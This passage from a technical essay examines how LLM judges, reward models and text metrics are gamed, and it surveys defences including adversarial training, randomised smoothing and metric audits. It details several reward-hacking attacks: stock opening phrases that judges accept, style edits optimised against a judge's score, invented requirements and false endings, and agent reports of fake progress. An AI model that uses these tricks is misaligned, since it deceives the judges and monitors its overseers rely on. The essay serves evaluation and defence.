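| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, with extra examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An entrant trying to game a benchmark would submit whichever response works best, so the worst case is the figure that matters. GPT-4o would have approved one opening sentence on more than half of a set of school arithmetic problems. An entrant who knew nothing about the judge could have tried that sentence at no cost.

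Judges that graded ordinary answers well could still accept these responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90), yet it accepted these responses more than four times as often. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen model's average acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the smaller one's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, lowered the larger model's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on the arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on a set of general reasoning questions.

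Zhao and colleagues also retrained the judge. They took the 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to build Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. They made sure that none of the added responses matched the ten test responses. The retrained judge, Master-RM-7B, agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement, from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent, had already come from Multi-sub RM's specialised training, and the truncated responses dealt with much of what was left. The test covers only the kind of response that the training was meant to address, so a search for new weaknesses in Master-RM-7B might still find one.

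*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a language model trained for 500 steps using only an unprotected judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The model obtained 216 wrong approvals. It produced repetitive gibberish for a while, then began submitting empty answers, which made up 200 of the 216. A hardened judge rarely gave wrong approvals, and those it gave were for coherent mathematical working with a mistake in it, which a tired human marker might also approve.

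### How newer judges fare

Researchers still test newer judges for the most basic weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often several judges, including a model from the Qwen3.6 series, wrongly accept worthless answers, such as an opening phrase with nothing after it. It tests each judge in the exact configuration later used to supply training rewards, so researchers can find a weakness before a model in training exploits it.

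Subtler manipulation works on at least some judges from 2025. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, start with a good answer and change only its style, for example its length or tone, using eight kinds of edit that are meant to leave the meaning alone. The attacker sees nothing but the judge's score and may ask for only 25. To use these well, the program treats each edit as a bet with unknown odds. If x is a list of numbers that describes the question and the current answer, it chooses the edit b with the highest value of

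x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x).

The first term estimates, from the results so far, how much the edit will raise the score. The second is large for edits that the program has seldom tried on similar answers, so the program keeps exploring until it has some evidence about each edit. A second language model carries out the edit, the judge scores the result, and the program updates θ_b and A_b.

The method succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time against five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and typically added one or two points on a nine-point scale. Any increase counts as a success, and a judge whose scores vary slightly between runs will sometimes produce one by chance, so the average gain is better evidence than the success rate. Unlike the constant answer, these texts are real answers that would pass a human reader's inspection.

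It is less clear whether attacks carry over from one judge to another. Yang and colleagues found that each judge had its own stylistic weaknesses and that edits tuned for one judge did not readily work on another. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* that few studies focus on how well judges withstand attacks.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack that did transfer from one judge to another. A language model trained against a small open judge learned, without anyone designing the attack, to attach false endings to its input and to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and its rival's didn't. The model also did very well on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, tended to treat the invented requirements as real. Perhaps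 an attack that exploits how judges process a prompt transfers better than one that exploits a particular judge's stylistic preferences, but these studies don't test that directly.

Some newer judges do better because they check claims against evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) studies judges that use screenshots and an AI agent's own account of its reasoning to decide whether the agent has completed a computer task. When the researchers rewrote the account to include progress that never happened, GPT-4o's rate of wrongly reported successes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. The newer gpt-5-mini was less affected, apparently because it relied more on the screenshots. As with the near-empty answers, a judge's accuracy on honest accounts was a poor guide to its accuracy on false ones.

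### What secrecy changes

Keeping a model's parameters private makes an attack harder. An attacker with the weights on their own machine can compute a full gradient with about as much compute as one training step, and can experiment without anyone noticing. Through an interface, estimating the same gradient for a small image takes thousands of queries, which the owner can charge for, count or refuse. An attack is much easier when it doesn't need a gradient. Yang and colleagues needed 25 scores for each answer, and the hand-written constant answer depended mainly on reading a public template.

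Secrecy also lets the owner limit the number of attempts, but this protects a fixed benchmark less well than one that changes, because entrants can accumulate what they learn over the years and pool their results. An entrant allowed one submission a week will have made 260 after five years. By the formula for random submissions, that would be enough to score about 66 per cent on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions without reading any of them. An annual competition that replaces its test set and metric makes what entrants learned in earlier years useless.

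The largest effect of lacking query access is probably on reliability. An attacker who can query the target can check whether an attack works before submitting it, but one who has only a surrogate has to guess. The guess may be badly wrong, as it was for the transfer attack on the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. Persuasive text presumably seemed promising too, but its win rate with the judge was below 1 per cent. This uncertainty ends once somebody finds a universal output, because others can then copy it for as long as the benchmark is in use.

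## Defences for classifiers and for text metrics

The one network that largely withstood the transfer attacks did so because of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, and the most robust image classifiers still use it. Researchers have begun to train text scorers the same way, but the results are weaker, partly because an attacker can submit any text, while an image attacker has to stay close to a given picture.

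### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, E[L(θ, x, y)], over images x with true classes y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is training. A developer alternates between the two:

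1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each image to find a perturbation that raises the current network's loss as far as possible.
3. Keep the original, correct labels and compute the loss on the perturbed images.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, treating the perturbations as fixed.
5. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones may no longer fool the changed network.

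Step 4 is valid even though changing the parameters can also change which perturbation is worst. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image gives a loss of 2.0 and the next worst gives 1.5. A small enough change to the parameters can't reverse their order, so the worst-case loss is still the loss for the first perturbation, and the two losses have the same gradient.

In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine measurement, an attacker cut the accuracy of the fine one to 13 per cent, so adversarial training would teach a classifier to ignore the fine measurement. With seven attack steps per image, adversarial training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

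If the inner maximum were low for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. But projected gradient descent only approximates that maximum, so it may miss weaknesses that remain in the trained network. The protection is also specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. A network trained against L∞ perturbations gains only limited robustness under other norms, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

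### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and gives the answer that f chooses most often:

g(x) = arg max_c P(f(x + η) = c).

Each number in the noise η comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

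R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that f calls 90 per cent of the noisy copies "cat" and 10 per cent "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28,

R ≈ 0.25 × 2.563 ≈ 0.64.

This follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the photograph. An attacker who shifts the photograph shifts the whole cloud, and wins if more than half of it lands on images that f labels "dog". The attacker's best case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with every "dog" on the far side. Before the shift, only 10 per cent of the cloud lies beyond this boundary, so the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any shorter shift leaves most of the cloud on the "cat" side. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot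 certify a larger radius.

An L2 distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about three brightness steps. The certificate covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but not the whole L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows L2 distances of up to 1.74.

Nobody can compute the probabilities for a neural network exactly, so the owner estimates them from many noisy copies of each image. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high confidence rather than certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show.

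| L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Images correctly classified with a certificate | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An attacker can change 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each within a distance of 1.0. Smoothing works with networks of any size or design, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

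### Why many defences failed on re-examination

Most proposed defences have been shown to stop certain attacks but have not been proven secure. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly resisted attackers with white-box access. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, which stopped gradient attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples.

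| What goes wrong with the gradient | Example | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no useful derivative | Rounding pixels to a few brightness levels | Run the step as usual, but use the derivative of a similar smooth function |
| The network's answer varies at random | Randomly resizing each image first | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes in a very long computation | Cleaning the image in a repeated loop | Search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged |

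Attackers can easily get around a defence that rounds pixel values. A rounded value stays constant until it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. But a rounded image looks much like the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

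With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9 per cent, and the seventh's to 55 per cent. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its developers' figures.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a hidden gradient. One gradient step may work better than many, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack may also sometimes fail even when it can change the image without limit, which should guarantee success.

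Later researchers knew about these problems and usually tested their defences with attacks designed for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still overcame all thirteen recent defences they chose. Three were ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks. One trained its networks to make varied predictions, and its inventors had reported 48 per cent accuracy under attack. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26 per cent. Running it for 250 steps cut accuracy to 10 per cent, and repeating it three times per image cut it to 7 per cent. A newer attack succeeded on the remaining images.

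Another defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer, which made the network's output jump abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small changes to each image, and accuracy fell from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent. The network had already been adversarially trained, and adding the defence made it less robust.

No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. This limits what automated tests can show. AutoAttack's inventors had tried it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two of them, while attacks designed for those two defences succeeded completely.

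*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on testing, describes two more re-examinations of defences, both from 2025. One found that diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean perturbed pictures, collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness. The other found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings.

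### The present state of image defences

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 46 per cent of images correctly under projected gradient descent. In July 2026 the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. An attacker can therefore still make about a fifth of its correct answers wrong with changes that a person would hardly notice.

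*VanillaBench* compares the ordinary accuracy of 186 robust models from four RobustBench tracks with that of ordinarily trained models. The last column of the table gives the average loss in accuracy relative to an ordinarily trained network with the same or a similar architecture.

| Track | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Average loss across all models |
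|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. In about half of the comparisons, the ordinary network has only a related architecture, because nobody has published the accuracy of one with the same architecture as the robust model. A few robust models beat their counterparts, by at most 0.40 points. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of any design reaches 99.5 per cent accuracy, 5.9 points above the most robust one.

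The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. A later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), reports an add-on that makes several adversarially trained networks more robust. It, too, slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Metrics that test for entailment

One defence for text metrics is to change what they measure. BERTScore and similar metrics reward similarity, and a wrong translation can be very similar to a right one. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) gives the example of a reference about 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine and a candidate about five Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia. It proposes using natural language inference instead, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

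A network trained for this task outputs three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. For translation, Chen and Eger generally use the average entailment probability in both directions:

score = ½ [e(reference → candidate) + e(candidate → reference)].

Suppose a candidate omits half of the reference. The reference still entails the candidate, perhaps with probability 0.9, but the candidate entails the reference with probability only 0.1. The score is then 0.5, so the omission lowers the score even though everything in the candidate is true.

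The robustness test gave each metric a reference and two candidates. One was a correct paraphrase with different wording, and the other copied the reference except for one kind of error. For a sentence about trade worth "$100 billion", the paraphrase had "one hundred billion dollars" and the copy had "$814 billion". The metric passed if it scored the paraphrase higher, so random guessing would pass half the time. NLI-R and NLI-D are the entailment metrics, built on two different networks.

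| Metric | Correct choices | Correlation with human ratings of passages | Correlation with human ratings of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single-sentence version | 32.9% | 0.380 | 0.757 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 0.676 | 0.808 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| NLI-R | 85.0% | 0.451 | 0.756 |
| NLI-D | 86.6% | 0.439 | 0.770 |

The entailment metrics were the most robust but much worse at rating ordinary translations. They did better on summaries, where they matched or beat existing metrics on several measures. Without a reference, they had little or no advantage on the adversarial test, and their correlation with ratings of translated passages fell to 0.221 and 0.149.

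Chen and Eger therefore combined entailment scores with metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT. Giving the entailment score a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore a weight of 0.8 raised correlation with human ratings of passages by about 4 per cent and accuracy on the adversarial test by about 24 per cent. The same weighting made BLEURT more robust but slightly worse at rating ordinary translations.

Entailment metrics were mostly no better than chance at detecting fluency errors, such as shuffled words, which COMET and BLEURT usually detected. The test also used kinds of damage chosen in advance, and nobody searched for texts that exploit the entailment networks. These networks are neural classifiers, like the ones that word-substitution attacks already fool.

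Measured accuracy also depends on which texts are compared. Chen and Eger note that another study found modern metrics right over 95 per cent of the time, because it compared each damaged translation with its own undamaged version. A damaged copy of the reference is much harder to reject when the alternative is an unfamiliar paraphrase.

### Training text scorers on attacks

Metric developers already include some artificial errors in their training data, as in MetricX-25. Adversarial training goes further by searching for inputs that exploit weaknesses in the current scorer.

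Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied it to search engines' ranking models and to reward models. For each training text t they made a damaged version t′, for example by swapping letters. They then added a penalty whenever the damage raised the score s:

penalty = w · max(0, s(t′) − s(t))².

If the original scores 2.0 and the damaged version scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the damaged version scores 1.8, there is no penalty. They also perturbed the token embeddings with a projected gradient step. The perturbed embeddings don't have to match real words because they are used only for training.

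To test the reward models, they took prompts with a better and a worse answer and edited the worse one until it scored higher. The search tried 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the better answer and counted any rise in score as a success. The table shows how often each attack worked.

| Attacks used in training | Typing errors | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
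|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on an attack mostly helped against that same attack. Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model still worked almost every time after combined training, though they took an average of 83.1 steps, up from 48.6. These swaps require only query access. The gradient-guided swaps, which require access to the parameters, became considerably less effective.

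Unlike image classifiers, the text scorers lost little or no ordinary accuracy. The reward models' average accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent, and the ranking models improved slightly. But the text scorers also gained much less robustness than image classifiers do, so these results don't show that text scorers can become robust without losing accuracy.

Tamber and colleagues also used the ordinary and the hardened reward models to train language models. In one comparison, an LLM judge preferred answers from the language model trained with the hardened reward model 46.1 per cent of the time, and answers from the one trained with the ordinary reward model 39.9 per cent. Training with the hardened model also moved the language model less far from its starting point, which is consistent with less gaming of the reward, but no human raters checked the answers.

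### Why a guarantee for small edits is not enough

Smoothing has a counterpart for word substitution. Suppose that a metric gives scores between 0 and 1, and its owner scores many versions of an n-word translation, each with all but k randomly chosen words hidden, and takes the average. If an attacker replaces d words, the result can change only for versions that show at least one of them. The average score therefore changes by at most

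1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With 20 words, of which four are visible, replacing one word can change the score by at most 0.20. Replacing three can change it by up to 0.51. Once the attacker replaces 17 words the bound reaches 1, the whole range of the scale, and the guarantee is empty. Someone who enters a benchmark writes all 20 words. The metric also has to judge a translation from a fifth of its words, which would probably make it much less accurate.

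Even for small edits, such a guarantee has a drawback for text metrics. An image classifier should ignore every change within the perturbation budget, because the right answer stays the same. But a single word such as *not* can reverse the meaning of a translation, and a metric whose score can fall by only 0.20 cannot penalise that error properly.

A guarantee that a score is stable also doesn't show that the score is right. If BLEURT came with a proof that small edits barely change its scores, slightly edited versions of the garbled hotel review would be certain to score almost as highly as the garbled review itself. Image tests avoid this problem because every picture has a known label, but a benchmark entrant doesn't have to start from any known text.

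The difference in freedom has large effects in practice. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models with synonym swaps and with freely written answers. For the second attack they trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T.

R₁ is the score from the target, which is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and T is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The factor λ is usually above 1. The language model therefore learns to write answers that get a high score from the target and a very low score from the second model. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but human annotators preferred the ordinary one.

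| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Freely written answers | What the successful answers had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 100% | Repeated the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 83.0% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 78.9% | No punctuation |

The annotators judged only about 50 answers for each attack, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

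### Repairing a scorer with its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The retrained reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for ordinary training.

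Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The whole process also took three times as much computing time as the usual training. The same attack supplied the training examples and tested the result, so a differently designed attack might still succeed, as happened with the thirteen image defences. A different attack might also succeed against the retrained judge that learned to reject near-empty answers.

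*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining. Many reward models end by computing a score w·h, where h is a list of numbers that represents the answer and w is a list of weights. Suppose that gamed answers differ from good ones mainly along a direction u, scaled to length one. Replacing w with

w′ = w − (w·u)u

makes w′·u = 0, so moving an answer along u no longer changes its score. *HARVE* removes several such directions, estimated from a small set of paired good and gamed answers. In tests on eight reward models, it beat fine-tuning at resisting 13 kinds of gaming and preserved the models' general ability. If features overlap inside the network, though, the deleted directions may also carry useful information. An attacker can also look for others that remain.

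### Ensembles of metrics

Averaging several metrics removes errors that they don't share. If k metrics have errors of equal variance v, and every pair of errors has a correlation c, the variance of the average error is

v [c + (1 − c)/k].

With c = 0.5, four metrics reduce the variance to 0.625v, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5v. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours texts on which all the metrics are wrong. Combining BLEURT with COMET prevented the collapse onto the hotel review, but only because COMET scored the review poorly.

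Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two reward models can identify bad answers. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for answers produced by their attack, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting extreme cases but poor for judging ordinary answers. It also misses any bad answer that both models score too highly. They report that in earlier reinforcement learning studies, combining reward models delayed gaming of the reward but did not prevent it.

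### Testing a metric before freezing it

The owner of a benchmark can find many of these weaknesses before anyone competes on it. The first step is to decide exactly what to freeze. For an LLM judge, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) includes the model, the prompt, the generation settings, the software that serves the model and the program that reads its verdict. Changing any of these creates a new judge, and earlier test results no longer apply. The owner should also write down the pass marks before seeing any results.

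The easiest tests to run use outputs that need no skill to produce. The owner scores each one on the whole test set, alongside the outputs of real systems.

| Output | How to make it | What to require | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One text for every source, such as a full stop, a stock opening phrase or the hotel review | Scores below the weakest real system | BLEURT and the hotel review |
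| Empty | Nothing, or only spaces | The lowest score, or rejection before scoring | Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers |
| Copied | The source, the prompt, or a good output for a different source | Scores below the weakest real system | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and repeated prompts |
| Shuffled | A good output with its words in random order | A clear drop in score | The entailment metrics |

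Judges that compare two answers should also be tested on identical answers, where the right verdict is a tie. In the study by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, although it made errors on blank ones. Test reports should therefore give separate results for ordinary and blank inputs. They should also account for sample size, because a judge that makes no errors in a small sample may still have a substantial error rate. If a judge makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence, which is 2.9 per cent for 102 trials.

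A judge that always declares a tie would pass that test, and a metric that gives every text a low score would pass most of the others. The owner must also check that the metric can tell good outputs from bad. On 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers. It chose the better of two different answers 82.4 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt, but only 58.8 per cent with a stricter one. The check should include human ratings of very good outputs, because a frozen metric will increasingly have to rank those. Pairs like Chen and Eger's, in which one text contains a wrong number, name or negation and the other is an accurate paraphrase, test whether the metric detects small but serious errors.

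The last and most expensive test is to optimise a system against the metric:

1. **Tune a competent system on the metric's score.** Use several methods, such as choosing among many candidates, reinforcement learning and a direct search for universal outputs. Someone who knows how the metric works should adapt the attacks to it, and the owner should let them use the parameters even if entrants will never see them.
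2. **Keep going until more effort stops helping.** The image defence that fell from 48 per cent to zero had passed a test with only ten attack steps. If the score of a freely written text hardly rises at all, the likeliest explanation is a weak search.
3. **Save outputs at several stages** and give them to human raters, mixed with outputs from the untuned system and with human translations. The raters should not know which is which.
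4. **Compare the two gains.** Suppose that tuning adds 0.051 to a system's COMET-22 score, three times the gap at which raters would probably see a difference. If the raters find no improvement, entrants can buy a large lead without translating any better.
5. **Repair the metric and attack it again with methods that played no part in the repair.** Training against one kind of attack gave Tamber and colleagues little protection against some others, so a repeat of the original attack would make the repair look better than it is.

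The raters' results also show how far a system can be optimised against the metric before human ratings stop rising with the score. If ratings rise for the first 200 training steps and then fall, the metric may still be useful for comparing systems that nobody has tuned on it, and its owner can publish the 200-step limit with the benchmark. As with AutoAttack, a pass means only that these attacks failed, so the owner should keep a budget for human ratings after the freeze and use it first on any entry whose score jumps unexpectedly.

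## Does resistance to gaming require public parameters?

A metric's owner can run all of these tests privately, fix whatever fails, and freeze the result without publishing any weights. If resistance to gaming requires public parameters, such a metric should still be easy to game.

### The argument for publication

The argument rests on three premises:

- Nobody knows that a metric resists gaming until strong attacks on it have failed.
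- The strongest attacks need the metric's parameters.
- Outsiders can try those attacks only if the owner publishes the parameters.

If all three are true, outsiders cannot know that an unpublished metric is resistant, but that doesn't make the metric easy to game. Suppose two organisations hold identical copies of a metric and one publishes its copy. Both copies give every text the same score, so any universal output for one is also universal for the other. The only difference is that entrants can find such a text more easily with the public copy.

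Publishing a metric can strengthen it only if outsiders report weaknesses and the owner fixes them. A frozen metric can't be fixed, so an owner who wants this help has to publish a candidate version before the freeze. Later reports can only help people decide which entries to distrust and when to retire the metric.

In image research, one network became robust before outsiders could inspect it. Mądry and colleagues used the parameters of their CIFAR-10 classifier to harden it, and Athalye and colleagues later measured about the same robustness as the developers had. The developers needed the parameters to harden the network, but publishing them only let others confirm the result. The evidence for text is much thinner. The hardened reward model of Bukharin and colleagues withstood the attack that had supplied its training examples, but this is little evidence that it would withstand other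 attacks.

### Must strong attacks have failed?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works. Ordinary testing is a poor way to show this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. A metric might be resistant, but there is no good reason to think so if nobody has tried to attack it.

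Proofs are an exception. An outsider can check a certificate from randomised smoothing with query access alone, by collecting the underlying classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of an image. But these certificates don't cover freely written text.

Publishing a metric's parameters also doesn't guarantee that anyone will attack it. BLEURT appeared in 2020 and is free to download, but Yan and colleagues didn't report its universal outputs until 2023. A public metric may have no known weaknesses because few people have looked for them.

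### Do the strongest attacks need the parameters?

In principle, an attacker with the parameters can do everything an attacker without them can. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend testing against an attacker with full knowledge, because a defence that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones, but not vice versa. This reasoning holds only if the tester also tries attacks that need no gradient, because these sometimes succeed where gradient attacks fail.

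Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) report an extreme case in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They combined four image classifiers, each trained on images whose pixels had been shuffled with a different secret key. The combination classified 98.27 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Three gradient attacks from AutoAttack left its accuracy at 98.18 per cent or higher, but Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's output scores, cut it to 1.54 per cent. An attacker who sends queries doesn't need the keys, because the classifier's owner applies them to each incoming image before classifying it.

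Gradients matter even less for text. The hotel review came from a search that used only BLEURT's scores, and word swaps that need only query access still fooled the reward models that Tamber and colleagues had hardened. Testers who can make many queries can therefore mount severe attacks on a text metric without its parameters. Having the parameters still makes testing easier and more thorough, because testers can run unlimited trials on their own machines and look inside the network for directions that raise the score.

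### Can outsiders test an unpublished metric?

WMT already runs a limited form of outside testing without requiring developers to publish their metrics' weights. Outside researchers build "challenge sets" of difficult translations, and developers run their competing metrics on these sets. In the task where metrics mark errors within a translation, WMT sends the predictions back to the researchers who built the sets. This testing is much weaker than an attack by optimisation because the researchers cannot use the results of one attempt to design thousands of others.

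An owner could also give the weights to a few auditors under contract and let them publish their findings. The auditors could run every test that the public could. But the owner chooses them, and a small team may miss the attack that works, as the developers of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues overcame did. Publishing the weights brings in people the owner would never have thought to invite, and it lets anyone repeat their results.

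The auditors may also have tested a different metric from the one that scores the entries. The owner can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day of the freeze. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same string is practically impossible. The auditors can compute the hash of their copy and compare it with the published one. If the owner eventually releases the weights, anyone can check them against the hash and rescore old entries to see whether the published scores were correct.

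A metric can resist gaming without public parameters, and the owner's auditors can confirm that resistance to people who trust them. Publishing the parameters is necessary, or at least very hard to replace, for convincing people who trust neither the owner nor the auditors.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. Modern cryptography follows it by publishing its algorithms and keeping only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a defence shouldn't depend on hiding its method, even from attackers who have only query access. They allow a small secret, generally on the conditions that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

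Fresh random numbers for each input satisfy these conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers that the defender adds to every output does not. Suppose a classifier would return the scores 4.1, 3.8 and −2.0 without the added numbers, but returns 4.6, 3.5 and −1.0 with them. An attacker who knows both sets of scores can subtract the first from the second to find the secret numbers, which are 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0.

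By this standard, the weights of a frozen metric are a poor choice of secret. Replacing them means training a new metric, whose scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The weights also fail the second condition, because entrants can train a surrogate on the scores the owner reports. Hidden test passages come closer to meeting both conditions, especially with the Ladder, but hiding them doesn't fix the scoring function's flaws.

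AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, designed an image defence to meet both conditions. They divided each image into small blocks, altered every block in the same way using a secret key, and trained a classifier on the altered images. The algorithm is public, and the owner can replace the key by retraining the classifier. They tried three alterations: shuffling the pixel values, inverting half of them, and encrypting half of them with a standard method called FFX. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 pixel blocks. An undefended network was 95.45 per cent accurate.

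| Alteration | Ordinary accuracy | Success of attacks on a surrogate with the attacker's own key | Success after a step-by-step key search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 91.84% | 5.07% | 3.70% |
| Inversion | 93.41% | 1.49% | 77.76% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 6.41% | 3.27% |

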